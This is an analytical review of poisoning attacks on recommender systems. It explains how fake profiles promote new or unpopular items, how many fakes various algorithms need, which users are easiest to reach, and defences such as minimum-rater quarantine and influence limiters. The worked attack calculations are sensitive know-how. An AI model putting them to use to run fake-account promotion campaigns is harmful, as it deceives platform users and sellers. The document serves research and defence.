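In the click model, a strictly new item has no terms in the right-hand sum, so its vector and its score for every user are zero. It needs 255 fake profiles to reach the cutoff in the table above, only six more than the item with 5 real clicks. In this model, a new item is therefore only slightly harder to promote than one that a few people have clicked.

An attacker has more control over the direction of a new item's vector than an established item's, because the new item's vector comes entirely from the fakes. Suppose the 1,000 users are 500 thriller readers with the vector (1, 0) and 500 cookery readers with the vector (0, 1). If all ten fakes imitate thriller readers, a new book's score is 0.038 for thriller readers and 0 for cookery readers. If five fakes imitate each group, the score is 0.019 for everyone, because only five fakes move the book's vector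 in each direction. If all the fakes imitate thriller readers, it takes 129 of them to reach 0.335, but only half of the users will see the book.

Fake profiles need to click filler items as well as the new book to promote it to real users. If they clicked only the new book, their vectors and the book's vector would depend only on each other. The model could then fit those clicks using a direction that no real user shares, and real users' recommendations would not change. Clicks on established thrillers give the fake profiles vectors close to those of real thriller readers, and the book's vector then moves in the same direction.

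### The trade-off in item-to-item filtering

Item-to-item filtering doesn't learn vectors, but it limits new items in a similar way. With click data, the similarity between two items is commonly measured by the cosine, which is the number of users who clicked both items divided by the square root of the product of the items' total clicks.

In a second illustrative example, ten fakes click a new item and one established item. If the established item has 1,000 real clicks, the similarity is 10/√(10 × 1,010), or 0.10. If it has 40 real clicks, the similarity is 10/√(10 × 50), or 0.45. Ten fakes therefore create a strong link only to an item with few real users, so the new item reaches few people through it. Raising the similarity with the popular item to 0.45 would take 250 fakes, because that level requires one fake for every four real users of the established item.

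Having no history makes the new item easier to promote here. If it already had 200 real clicks from other people, ten fakes would give it a similarity of only 0.10 with the 40-click item, because the 200 clicks enlarge the denominator. The same ten fakes could also click 25 items with 40 clicks each, which would give the new item a similarity of 0.45 with all of them. If no real user had clicked more than one of the 25, the links would reach 1,000 people.

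But a strong link to one item doesn't guarantee a recommendation, because item-to-item systems typically add up an item's similarities to everything the user has clicked. A new item with a similarity of 0.45 to one of those items scores 0.45, while a rival with a similarity of 0.1 to ten of them scores 1.0. Many systems also compare each item only with its closest neighbours, so a weak link to a popular item may not count at all. The item-to-item system attacked in Tang and colleagues' experiments used the 50 nearest neighbours.

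That victim also used a different similarity measure, the Jaccard index, which is the number of users who clicked both items divided by the number who clicked either. On this measure, the two links in the example have strengths of 0.01 and 0.20, so the trade-off between strength and reach is steeper.

### Are unpopular items farther from users?

The papers that report the cold-start limitation explain it differently. Tang and colleagues suggested that cold items may lie farther from users. They plotted the positions of fake users but did not report how far cold and popular items were from real ones. Xie and colleagues repeat this explanation, citing Tang's and Lin's papers, and add that unpopular items have "less stable embeddings" (vectors). They call greater distance a likely cause in one passage and state both causes as fact in another, but they measured neither distance nor stability.

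"Farther" can mean two things in a model that multiplies vectors. The score is

length of user vector × length of item vector × cosine of the angle between them

so an item can score low because its vector is short or because it points away from the user. In the first worked example every vector points the same way, and the cold item still fails. A difference in length is enough to produce the limitation.

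In *Test-Time Embedding Normalization for Popularity Bias Mitigation*, Kim, Park and Kim (2023) studied popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favour items that are already popular. They trained LightGCN on Gowalla, Yelp and MovieLens data with two training objectives, BPR and sampled softmax, which compares each clicked item with a sample of items the user has not clicked. Across the six combinations of dataset and objective, the correlation between an item's popularity and the length of its vector was between 0.47 and 0.84.

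The effect of popularity on direction depended on the training objective. With sampled softmax, the angle mostly separated items that users wanted from items they did not, regardless of popularity. With BPR, popular items also pointed towards users who had no interest in them. Unpopular items are therefore disadvantaged by vector length under both objectives, and by direction mainly under BPR.

Kim and colleagues then ranked items by angle alone, ignoring the length of each item's vector. On the Gowalla dataset, the recommender trained with sampled softmax showed popular and unpopular items about equally often. In a test that gave every item the same chance of appearing, the share of relevant items in the top 20 lists rose from 7.5% to 14.2%. Vector length therefore accounted for much of unpopular items' disadvantage in that model.

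Kim and colleagues did not test fake profiles, but their change would probably make new items much easier to promote. In the example with two groups of readers, a single fake thriller reader can point a new book's vector exactly at the thriller readers. If books were ranked by angle, the new book would rank above an established book for those readers, even though its vector would be very short. The established book, which both groups like equally, has a cosine of only 0.71 with each group. A platform that made this change to treat small sellers more fairly would lose some of its protection against fake accounts.

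*Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) explains why the vectors of popular and niche items point in different directions. Each click pulls an item's vector towards the person who clicked. A popular item has a large and varied audience, so the combined pull is strong and towards the average user. A niche item moves towards its own small audience, so it may be far from the average user but close to the people who want it. This hinders an attacker mainly when they are trying to reach everyone.

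A short vector can also keep an item out of every user's list. *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (2021) notes that vector lengths may differ greatly when some items have orders of magnitude more ratings than others, which makes it uncertain whether some items can reach any user's list. If two vectors point the same way and one is ten times as long, the item with the shorter vector ranks below the other for every user who would like either item.

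Popularity and vector length are not always linked. *Closing the Long-Short View Gap in Sequential Recommendation without Cached History* (2026) examined SASRec, a sequential recommender that Du's group also attacked, on data from the shopping site Taobao. With ordinary scoring, vector lengths varied irregularly between 0.8 and 1.5, and popular and unpopular items were heavily mixed in latent space. Du's group found popular items far easier to promote on SASRec, though on other datasets and with a different kind of attack. If vector lengths were similar in those experiments, something other than length must have made the unpopular items harder to promote.

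### Are their vectors less stable?

There is direct evidence that unpopular items have less stable vectors. In *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of matrix factorisation ten times each on the same data, changing only the random starting values. They compared the top ten recommendations from different runs, measuring overlap as the number of items two lists shared divided by the number that appeared in either. The overlap was between 0.60 and 0.78 on MovieLens-1M, depending on the method, and between 0.05 and 0.28 on BookCrossing, a collection of book ratings.

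The vectors also changed, and those of less popular items changed more. Gabbolini and colleagues explain that training updates a popular item's vector many times, which erases the effect of its starting values. An item with few interactions gets few updates, so its vector stays closer to where it happened to start. This explanation should apply less to the weighted method in the first worked example, where every blank also contributes to the item's vector.

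This kind of instability could plausibly weaken an attack, because the attacker designs fakes around the target's vector in the surrogate model, and the victim model may put the same item somewhere else. SharpAP designs fakes to keep working when the model's parameters shift, so it should help unpopular items most if instability is the main obstacle. In Xie and colleagues' results, it helped popular items more, even in percentage terms. On BPR, adding SharpAP to Tang's attack raised the hit ratio by 38% for popular films and by 17% for unpopular ones. This is evidence against instability as the main obstacle but does not rule it out, because SharpAP accounts only for small parameter shifts.

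A more direct test would be to attack a model with more stable vectors. Gabbolini and colleagues built one by making each item's vector a weighted combination of its own values and those of similar items. This reduced the average share of recommended items that changed between runs from more than 50% to fewer than 25%. If unpopular items were easier to promote in that model, instability would be a more convincing explanation, although sharing information between similar items could also help the attacker in other ways.

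"Unstable" can also mean that a few new ratings move the vector a long way, which should make the attack easier. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) measured this on MovieLens-100K by adding real ratings in small blocks to an item that had none, and recording how far the vector moved after each block. The movements became small after roughly 100 ratings.

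Shams and Leith used this result to detect attacks. Once an item's vector has settled, a block of new ratings that moves it a long way is suspicious, and the platform can leave those ratings out of the next round of training. They tested the method only on items that already had at least 20 to 25 real ratings from each group of users. A new item's vector has not yet settled, so the method offers no protection when fake ratings can move the item most.

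## Why did an early study find new items easier to push?

Lam and Riedl reported in 2004 that new or obscure films were easy to promote on one of the two recommenders they attacked. That recommender predicts a rating by averaging over the people who have rated the item. If only fake users have rated an item, the prediction is close to the maximum. Most recommenders in later experiments work differently.

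### The MovieLens experiment

Lam and Riedl used 999,799 ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation site that their research group ran. Their 22 target films had between 0 and 2,654 ratings. Eleven had fewer than 100, and four had more than 1,000. Each of the 25 to 100 fake profiles rated the whole catalogue and gave all 22 targets a 5.

With user-to-user filtering, 100 of the better-informed fake profiles raised the average number of target films in a user's top 40 from 0.57 to 11.5. With item-to-item filtering, the average reached only 0.52.

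Lam and Riedl then checked which films had gained most. With user-to-user filtering, a film's number of ratings accounted for 87% of the variation in how much the attack increased its presence in top-40 lists (r² = 0.874), and films with fewer ratings were easier to push. Half of the target films ended up in the average user's list, so the gains were not just large percentages of a tiny baseline. The evidence on new items is thinner, because only one of the 22 films had no ratings.

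Popularity had no such link with list presence in item-to-item filtering, and it was a poor guide to prediction shift in both systems. The size of the shift depended more on how well liked the film already was.

### Why one fake user can be enough

The user-to-user system predicts user u's rating of film i as

r̄ᵤ + Σᵥ wᵤᵥ (rᵥᵢ − r̄ᵥ) / Σᵥ |wᵤᵥ|

Here r̄ᵤ is the user's average rating. The sums cover the user's neighbours, v, the 20 most similar people among those who have rated the film. Each neighbour contributes the difference between their rating of the film, rᵥᵢ, and their average rating, r̄ᵥ. The weight wᵤᵥ is the correlation between the two users' ratings, and the system ignores anyone whose similarity is below 0.1.

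Suppose a user's average rating is 3.5 and each fake profile's average is 3.6, the average rating in the MovieLens data. A fake profile that gives the target film a 5 rates it 1.4 points above its own average. If only fake profiles have rated the film, the user's predicted rating is 3.5 + 1.4 = 4.9. If 5 of 20 equally weighted neighbours are fake, and the other 15 rate the film at their own average, the predicted rating is 3.5 + (5 × 1.4)/20 = 3.85.

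In the first case, the number of fakes makes no difference. A single fake's weight appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels out, so one fake with a similarity just above 0.1 produces the same 4.9 as a hundred close matches. An established film that all 20 neighbours rated a full point above their averages would get only 4.5.

The calculation leaves out the thousands of people who have never rated the new film. But in matrix factorisation trained on clicks, their blanks keep the item's score low, which is why the new item in the earlier example needed 255 fake profiles.

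A film with only a few real ratings is still easy to push. One of Lam and Riedl's target films had seven ratings. Even if all seven raters were among the user's 20 neighbours and gave the film their own average rating, the 13 fakes in the remaining places would bring the prediction to 4.41. For the film with 2,654 ratings, a fake would have to resemble the user more closely than nearly all the real raters do to become a neighbour.

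The results fit this explanation. With 25 of the better-informed fakes, the average top 40 contained 7.9 target films, and using 100 fakes added only 3.6 more. A reviewer suggested that the small neighbourhood of 20 made the system easy to attack, so Lam and Riedl repeated some experiments with 500 neighbours. The results barely changed, and the system was slightly easier to attack overall with the larger neighbourhood.

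The formula may also explain why popularity predicted list presence but not prediction shift. Two obscure films may both end up with predicted ratings of 4.9, which puts both near the top of the list. If one started at 2 and the other at 4, their prediction shifts are 2.9 and 0.9.

Item-to-item filtering predicts a user's rating of a film by averaging their ratings of the 20 most similar films they have rated. Fake profiles can influence which films count as similar, but they can't change the user's ratings of them. A user who has never rated a film above 4 will therefore never get a prediction above 4. Because of this, a target film with no real ratings doesn't automatically reach the top of the list, which may be why Lam and Riedl found no link with popularity for this algorithm.

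Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer item-to-item filtering and to protect new items with early ratings from a trusted source, such as professional critics or volunteers. They were motivated partly by a long-standing MovieLens user who was convinced that people frequently promoted new films dishonestly. They "looked hard" for signs of this and found none.

Mobasher and colleagues used almost the same user-to-user formula in 2005 and confirmed that it was easier to attack than item-to-item filtering. They chose 50 target films to match the ratings distribution of the whole catalogue but did not report results by popularity, so their experiment neither supports nor contradicts the finding about obscure films.

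### A later comparison of new and established films

Seminario's doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating Accuracy and Robustness Impacts of Power User Attacks* (2015), tested the difference more directly. Its fake profiles imitated "power users", people whose ratings influence many other users' recommendations. Seminario added 300 fakes, equal to about 5% of the real users, to MovieLens-1M and attacked a user-to-user recommender with 50 neighbours. In one set of 50 targets, each film had at most one rating, while the other set was a random mix of new and established films with 280 ratings on average.

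Before the attack, the new films appeared in no top-40 lists and the mixed films in 1%. Afterwards, the new films appeared in 81% or 74% of lists, depending on which kind of power user the fake profiles imitated, and the mixed films in about 40%. The new films therefore gained about twice as many users. This supports Lam and Riedl's finding, and the test used far more new targets than theirs did.

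Seminario's explanation, which the formula also suggests, is that the fakes are usually the only profiles that have rated a new film. Another experiment supports this. Seminario cut the similarity weights of suspected power users, real and fake, to a tenth of their normal value, and the new films' hit ratio hardly changed. If every rater is a fake who gave the film a 5, the weighted average is 5 whatever the weights are. Only setting the weights to zero made a large difference, cutting the hit ratio to 16% or 9%.

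The hit ratio for the mixed films also stayed near 40% until the weights reached zero, so many of those hits may have come from films that few of a user's real neighbours had rated.

But a third kind of fake profile, modelled on the users with the highest total similarity to everyone else, put both new and mixed films in only about 4% of lists. In the version built for the smaller MovieLens-100K dataset, these fakes rated about 36 films each, compared with 318 and 395 for the other two kinds. A fake's rating counts only if the fake becomes a user's neighbour, which is less likely when it has rated few films.

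Seminario also found new films easier to promote with item-to-item filtering, where Lam and Riedl had found no link between a film's newness and how easy it was to promote. When fake profiles promoted 50 new films on MovieLens-100K, the two best versions of the attack put 4.5 to 11 of them in the average user's top 40. With a mixture of new and established films, the figure was 1.3 to 2.1. These profiles rated a limited set of influential films instead of the whole catalogue, so the recommender's type alone does not determine whether new items are easy to promote.

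### Success on graph-based, neighbour-based and deep recommenders

Three later papers also report success with unpopular items. Each promotes one item at a time and averages the results, usually over ten targets.

In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2018) attacked a recommender that links each user to the items they have rated. To score items for a user, it simulates a walk that starts at that user and follows links at random, favouring links with higher ratings. At each step, the walk has a 30% chance of jumping back to the start. The system recommends the items where the walk spends the most time.

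A fake account adds a route from a user to a filler item that both have rated, then to the fake account, and then to the target item. If four real users and one fake account gave the filler item the same rating, the walk goes from that item to the fake account one time in five. With 59 real users, the chance would be one in 60. This helps explain why the attack worked much better on a collection of Amazon video ratings, which averages 4.5 ratings per item, than on MovieLens-100K, which averages 59.

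Fang and colleagues define an unpopular item as one with at most five ratings. With fake profiles equal to 5% of real users, unpopular videos reached the top ten of 28% of users, but unpopular films reached only 1.3%. Fakes equal to just 1% of real users multiplied the hit ratio of unpopular videos by about 580. But that ratio started at 0.0001, or about five recommendations across all ten targets and 5,073 users, so a few more or fewer would change the multiple greatly.

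Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, attacked user-to-user filtering, but the recommender's formula treats new items very differently from Lam and Riedl's. It multiplies each of the 30 nearest neighbours' ratings of the item by that neighbour's similarity to the user, then adds up the results without dividing by the sum of the similarities.

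If every neighbour has a similarity of 0.5, an established item that 12 neighbours have rated 4 scores 12 × 4 × 0.5 = 24. A new item with one fake rating of 5 scores 2.5. To overtake the established item, it needs ratings of 5 from ten fake profiles among the 30 neighbours, whereas one would be enough under Lam and Riedl's formula.

Chen and colleagues' attack, UNAttack, chooses filler items that put fake profiles in as many neighbourhoods as possible. They call an item cold if it has fewer than five ratings and reaches under 0.1% of users before the attack, and warm if it already reaches more than 10%. They conclude that an attacker can turn a cold item into a warm one.

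Cold items passed the paper's own 10% threshold for success on two of its three datasets. With 2% fake profiles, they reached the top 20 of 11.4% of users on FilmTrust and 15.7% on Amazon video data, but only 6.8% on MovieLens-100K. Even on FilmTrust and Amazon, cold items reached fewer users after the attack than warm items had before it (40% and 19%).

Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, attacked neural matrix factorisation, which combines ordinary matrix factorisation with a neural network. They converted all ratings to clicks. They counted an item as unpopular if it had fewer than 6 ratings on MovieLens-100K, fewer than 10 on MovieLens-1M or fewer than 12 on the music site Last.fm. They had already removed artists with fewer than 10 listeners from the Last.fm data to avoid what they call the "cold start" problem, so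 the unpopular artists all had 10 or 11 listeners.

The table shows how much each paper's own attack raised the hit ratio, first for random target items and then for unpopular ones. In their largest attacks, Fang's and Huang's groups added fake profiles equal to 5% of the number of real users, while Chen's group added 2%. Chen's group counted hits in the top 20 recommendations, and the other two counted hits in the top 10.

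| Study and data | 1% fakes | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, MovieLens-100K | 0.0047 / 0.0042 | 0.0146 / 0.0131 |
| Fang and colleagues, Amazon video | 0.0606 / 0.0575 | 0.2947 / 0.2844 |
| Chen and colleagues, FilmTrust | 0.0823 / 0.0826 | 0.1216 / 0.1141 |
| Chen and colleagues, MovieLens-100K | 0.0145 / 0.0040 | 0.0854 / 0.0675 |
| Chen and colleagues, Amazon video | 0.1268 / 0.1205 | 0.1758 / 0.1568 |
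| Huang and colleagues, MovieLens-100K | 0.0021 / 0.0019 | 0.0126 / 0.0206 |
| Huang and colleagues, Last.fm | 0.0044 / 0.0023 | 0.0219 / 0.0158 |
| Huang and colleagues, MovieLens-1M | not reported | 0.0082 / 0.0060 |

Unpopular items gained less than random ones in 13 of the 15 comparisons, but usually not much less. In 13 of the 15, they gained at least 70% as much as the random items. On Gowalla, by contrast, tail venues gained on average less than a third as much as the most popular venues.

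The difference is smaller here partly because most items in a typical catalogue have few ratings, so a random item is usually unpopular. On Fang's Amazon data, even the average item would count as unpopular. Before the attacks, the random targets in these papers reached under 0.6% of users.

Only Chen and colleagues also tested warm items, those that were already popular. With 2% fake profiles, warm items on MovieLens-100K gained 0.167, about two and a half times as much as cold items. On Amazon, warm items gained 0.183 and cold items 0.157, while on FilmTrust cold items gained slightly more (0.114 against 0.099). Being popular already clearly helped on the dense MovieLens data, but helped little or not at all on the two sparser datasets.

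Huang's result on MovieLens-100K is the clearest case of unpopular items gaining more than random ones, but the numbers are small. With 47 fake profiles, unpopular films reached about 19 of the 943 users and random films about 14. With nine, unpopular films reached about two users and random films about four. The three simpler attacks in the same experiment worked better for random films even with the largest number of fake profiles.

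Huang and colleagues suggest that unpopular items had larger percentage gains because they face less competition. In their account, promoting an item also lifts the items correlated with it, which then compete for the same places, and an unpopular item has few correlated items. They did not test this explanation, and unpopular items would have larger percentage gains anyway because they start from a lower level.

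### Averages, sums and blanks

All of these experimenters except Huang's group on Last.fm used targets that were close to new, and many used MovieLens-100K, so recommenders can be compared on the same data. The next table shows how many users saw a film with few or no other ratings when fakes made up about 5% of users. Seminario's figures for the two neighbour-based systems are for the two more effective kinds of fake.

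| Recommender | Study | Real ratings per target | List length | Users reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, star ratings | Seminario | 1 | 40 | 96% |
| User-to-user filtering | Seminario | 1 | 40 | 70–75% |
| Neural matrix factorisation, star ratings | Lin and colleagues | At most 1 | 10 | 34% |
| Item-to-item filtering | Seminario | 1 | 40 | 21–22% |
| Neural matrix factorisation, clicks | Huang and colleagues | At most 5 | 10 | 2.1% |
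| Graph-based | Fang and colleagues | At most 5 | 10 | 1.3% |

The attacks and list lengths differ, so small gaps mean little. But the range is far too wide for list length to explain. If films were chosen at random, a given film would appear in 2.4% of top-40 lists and 0.6% of top-ten lists.

The two neural matrix factorisation results are the most informative to compare because they come from similar models on the same data, with nearly the same number of fakes and the same list length. The model trained on star ratings showed the target to about 16 times as many users as the model trained on clicks. Differences between the attacks could explain part of the gap, but it is what we would expect if blanks count against an item only in the click model.

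Missing ratings can't be the whole explanation, because the graph-based recommender doesn't treat them as evidence of dislike either. That system adds up the routes leading to an item, much as Chen's formula adds up neighbours' ratings. In both, an item with few raters starts with a low total that the attacker has to raise. A recommender that averages over raters has no such total, so a few fake profiles can move a new item straight to the top.

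When a recommender ranks items by a total, an attacker can promote an item more easily if little real evidence supports its competitors, as is the case in sparse data. This fits the much higher hit ratios that Fang's and Chen's groups obtained on Amazon data, even though their recommenders don't average.

Sparse data may also weaken the protection that blanks provide. Chen and colleagues tested their fake profiles on BPR, which learns from clicks. With 2% fakes, randomly chosen target items reached 41% of users on the Amazon data but only 2.5% on MovieLens-100K. The 48 fakes on Amazon outnumbered the average item's real ratings by about five to one. These figures should be treated with some caution, because the same table shows the simplest attack reaching 8.7% of Amazon users with 1% fakes but only 1.3% with 2%.

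### Requiring a minimum number of raters

An operator could refuse to recommend any item until enough people have rated it. Seminario mentions such a "new item quarantine" as one established way to protect new items. With a minimum of 20 raters, an attacker in Lam and Riedl's system would need 20 fakes instead of one. Even their smallest attack used 25, so the minimum would not have stopped it, and the film's predicted rating would still be 4.9 once it had enough raters.

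The minimum works better if it counts only accounts that the operator has reason to trust. An attacker then can't meet it with newly created fakes, and the trusted ratings also enter the average. If a user's neighbours are ten trusted raters and ten fakes, and each trusted rater gives the film their own average rating, the prediction falls from 4.9 to 4.2. But the system chooses neighbours by similarity, so an attacker with enough convincing fakes could displace the trusted raters.

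Another option is to add a constant to the bottom of the fraction, so that a prediction moves far from the user's average only when many neighbours support it. If every weight is 1 and the constant is 20, one fake raises the prediction from 3.5 to only 3.57. The established film that 20 neighbours rated a full point above their averages now gets 4.0 instead of 4.5. A new film needs 12 fakes to beat it instead of one, so the number of fakes matters again, as it does in Chen's formula.

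Both measures also hold back new items with genuine ratings. The formula treats a new film with one enthusiastic rating the same whether that rating is real or fake, so the operator can't slow the falsely promoted films without slowing the genuinely liked ones unless it knows more about the accounts.

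## What happens when the person receiving recommendations is new?

A new user, like a new item, gives the recommender little history to work with. There is much less evidence on how fake profiles affect new users than on how they affect new items. As *The Like Trap* (2026) notes, attackers typically try to promote an item to everyone, so researchers usually report one hit ratio for all users. Many also first remove users with short histories from the data. There are good theoretical reasons to expect fake profiles to miss new users, but also to expect new users to be easy to mislead.

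### Too few shared ratings

In user-to-user filtering, a fake profile affects someone only if the system counts it as a neighbour, which requires the two to have rated some of the same items. Lam and Riedl's recommender multiplied the correlation between two people's ratings by n/50, where n is the number of films both had rated, and ignored matches below 0.1. They say fakes with few ratings fail because this scaling makes their similarities too small to count, which implies that the cut-off comes after the scaling.

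Someone who has rated four films can then have a similarity of at most 4/50, or 0.08, with anyone. This is too low for any other profile, real or fake, to count as a neighbour. A user with 25 ratings shares all 25 with a fake profile that has rated every film, so their similarity can reach 0.5 if their ratings correlate perfectly. If the correlation is 0.4, the user needs at least 13 ratings before the fake profile can become a neighbour.

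The order of the two steps matters. If the system applied the cut-off first, a well-matched fake would remain a neighbour of the four-film user, with a weight of 0.08. Even that small weight would decide the prediction for a film that only the fake had rated.

Users just past the cut-off may be the most exposed. Suppose a newcomer has rated eight films, and a real user with identical tastes has rated four of them. Their similarity is 0.08, so the system ignores the real user, while a fake that has rated all eight can reach 0.16. Fakes may be the newcomer's only neighbours until the newcomer has rated enough films for real users to qualify. Lam and Riedl averaged their results over all users, so the results don't show whether this happened.

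This advantage depends on the fakes rating the whole catalogue. On MovieLens-1M, which has 3,404 films, Xie's group allowed each fake to rate 38. A fake that chose its 38 at random would share, on average, less than one of a newcomer's 25 films.

### Popularity lists and average ratings

If the general list shown to new users ranks items by number of ratings, a small attack hardly changes it. Films in Lam and Riedl's data had 294 ratings on average. A hundred fake profiles would give an unrated film 100 ratings, but 11 of the other 21 target films already had more than that.

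If the list ranks items by average rating instead, the same fakes give the film a perfect 5 and put it at the top. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) tested a nearest-neighbour recommender that predicts each film's average rating for anyone who has given fewer than two ratings. In a system like this, a film that only fakes have rated would reach the newest users most easily.

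### Few real ratings to outweigh a fake one

A user's ratings help a recommender identify which other profiles can predict that user's preferences. A new user has given few ratings, so a fake profile that does get matched with them may have more influence.

Yan and Van Roy analysed what they call linear recommenders, which learn a weighted mixture of the pattern in the real profiles and the pattern in the fakes. Suppose 10% of profiles are fake, and each rating a user gives is twice as likely under the real pattern as under the fake one. The fakes have 10% of the weight before a new user has rated anything, 5.3% after one rating and 0.7% after four.

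For any recommender of this kind, they proved that

average distortion over a user's first n ratings ≤ (1/n) ln(1/(1 − r))

Here r is the share of profiles that are fake, and distortion measures how far the fakes move the predicted probabilities of each rating. Multiplying both sides by n shows that the limit on total distortion doesn't depend on how many ratings the user gives, though all of that distortion could fall on the first few predictions.

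With 1% fakes, the bound implies that the first prediction for a newcomer can shift by at most 0.28 of a star on a five-star scale. Over the first 25 predictions, the typical (root-mean-square) shift is at most 0.06 of a star. Yan and Van Roy suggest that a site could ask newcomers for ratings before recommending anything. If 10% of ratings are fake, a system that normally predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time can keep its accuracy at 75% or better by asking for 21 ratings first.

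Yan and Van Roy also tested three recommenders on Netflix data, with 4,000 real profiles and between 444 and 4,000 fakes that promoted half of the 500 films. On all three, distortion fell as users rated more films, up to the maximum of 40. This supports the view that newcomers are easier to mislead, but fakes made up 10% to 50% of the profiles, far more than in most experiments. They measured changes in predicted ratings and did not check which films reached the top of a list.

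A longer rating history doesn't always help the user. The recommender has no basis for reducing the weight of fakes that agree with real users about everything except the target item. This is consistent with the bound, which limits the average distortion, because such fakes distort only one prediction. Yan and Van Roy also constructed a case in which nearest-neighbour predictions never improve. Each fake copies a real profile and fills its blanks with wrong ratings, so fakes remain a constant share of the neighbours however many ratings the user gives.

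### Newcomers in matrix factorisation

In matrix factorisation, a fake profile works by moving the target item's vector, which affects that item's score for every user, so the profile doesn't have to resemble the newcomer.

Suppose a newcomer has rated one thriller highly. The penalty on long vectors keeps the newcomer's vector short, but the vector still points towards thrillers. Halving its length would halve every item's score, so the ranking would stay the same. If fake profiles have pushed a new book to the top for thriller readers, the newcomer will see it at the top too. A user with no ratings has a vector of zero. Every item then gets the same score, so the system has to fall back on a general list.

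Shams and Leith's experiments on groups of users support the same conclusion. In their model, everyone in a group shares one vector, so a newcomer placed in the group gets the same predictions as its established members. When the recommender updated only item vectors, raising the number of real users in the targeted group from 2.5 to 10 times the number of fakes made almost no difference. Only people who rate the target item affect its vector, so newcomers who haven't rated it add no protection.

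When the fake profiles imitated one group to reach its members, they also raised the target item's predicted rating in the other three groups, because the groups' tastes overlapped. A newcomer whom the system places in a different group may therefore still see the item.

Shams and Leith suggest updating only the user vectors when new users join, and updating item vectors less often. This would slow the attack and give the operator time to look for suspicious ratings. It would also delay genuine new items, which have no useful vector until the next item update.

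### Results for less active users

Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra compared users who had more ratings than the median with users who had fewer in *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users* (2019). They used MovieLens-1M and a sample of Yelp's business ratings. Each attack tried to promote one low-ranked item to one user, and counted as a success if the item entered that user's top ten.

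In the first of the two attacks, the attacker knows some of the victim's tastes, opens an account with those tastes, sees what the system recommends to it, and gives those items high ratings in the fake profiles. In the second attack, the attacker knows which users resemble the victim and gives high ratings to the items those users rate most often. Each fake profile had about as many ratings as the average real user.

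The next table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over attacks with 2, 10, 20 and 50 fake profiles. Each pair lists the less active users first. SLIM is a method that learns how strongly a user's interest in one item predicts interest in another.

| Recommender | Yelp, tastes known | Yelp, similar users known | MovieLens, tastes known | MovieLens, similar users known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
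| User-to-user filtering | 0.750 / 0.800 | 0.850 / 0.875 | 0.302 / 0.092 | 0.621 / 0.459 |
| Item-to-item filtering | 0.067 / 0.350 | 0.625 / 0.742 | 0.155 / 0.108 | 0.302 / 0.133 |
| SLIM | 0.225 / 0.492 | 0.792 / 0.850 | 0.267 / 0.159 | 0.595 / 0.250 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.108 / 0.117 | 0.400 / 0.433 | 0.121 / 0.125 | 0.164 / 0.183 |
| Average | 0.288 / 0.440 | 0.667 / 0.725 | 0.211 / 0.121 | 0.420 / 0.256 |

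Less active users were harder to reach on Yelp in all eight comparisons, but easier to reach on MovieLens in six of eight. The two exceptions on MovieLens both involved matrix factorisation, and the differences were small. The averages showed the same pattern when Deldjoo and colleagues used 200 and 500 fake profiles, although many of those attacks succeeded every time.

Deldjoo and colleagues suggest that the less active Yelp users had rated too few items for an attacker to imitate them. On MovieLens, they argue, very active users have neighbours with long histories, which a few fake profiles can't outweigh. These explanations would fit both of the opposing arguments about newcomers, but the two datasets differ in more than the number of ratings, and the experiment did not vary that number alone.

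Only the less active Yelp users come close to being new. Users in the Yelp sample averaged about five ratings, so those below the median had very few. MovieLens-1M users averaged 166, and the dataset excludes anyone with fewer than 20. When the attacked recommender used user-to-user filtering, the attacks got the item into the top ten for most of the less active Yelp users. Fake profiles can therefore reach people with very short histories, at least when the attacker designs them for one person and uses up to 50 accounts.

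The size of the difference is uncertain. For the first attack on Yelp, Deldjoo and colleagues report that the effect on more active users was 2.4 times as large as on less active users. That figure is the average of four ratios, one of which is 5.2. Dividing the average success rates instead gives 1.5. The published figures are also consistent with a test of only about 30 user–item pairs per group. If the test was that small, the gap for matrix factorisation under that attack is one extra success in 120 attempts.

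Fake reviews on real sites had much weaker effects than simulated ones. Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera (2018), in *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?*, trained matrix factorisation on Amazon and Yelp data with and without reviews by suspected spammers. Those reviews shifted predicted ratings by 0.05 to 0.15 points, compared with 0.5 to 1.5 in earlier simulations. Users in these datasets averaged between 1.2 and 1.9 ratings, so most were nearly new. But the suspected spammers were not all promoting the same item, and the labels were rough. On Amazon, one favourable review that readers rated unhelpful was enough for a user to be labelled a spammer.

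In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that fake profiles on Gowalla were more likely to put a target venue in a user's top 50 if the recommender, LightGCN, fitted that user's clicks well. This could make newcomers easier or harder to reach, because a few clicks may be easy to fit, but a user with few clicks also gets few training updates.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly group users by something other than how new they are. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Wang and Ge, 2026) compares men with women. *Potent but Stealthy* (2025) reports that short histories are more vulnerable when an attacker replaces items in them. However, this attacker alters real users' records instead of adding fake profiles, and the comparison appears to be between datasets.

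*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured an attack's success among users whose latest click was on a chosen popular item. On one Amazon dataset, fake histories that placed the target item immediately after the popular one raised the target's top-ten hit ratio by 43 percentage points. Without that link, the gain was 0.1 points. A new user whose only click was on the popular item wouldqualify, but the comparison doesn't separate short histories from long ones.

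### When the fake account is new

A fake account also starts with no history, which an operator can use against the attacker. Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed giving new raters very little influence until their ratings prove useful. They summarised the method in a 2008 letter, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*.

The system records how much each new rating changes the prediction for a particular user. If that user later rates the item, the account that gave the earlier rating gains credit if it made the prediction more accurate and loses credit if it made the prediction less accurate. An account's next rating can do no more harm than its accumulated credit plus a small starting allowance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand and c is the most damage they may do in total.

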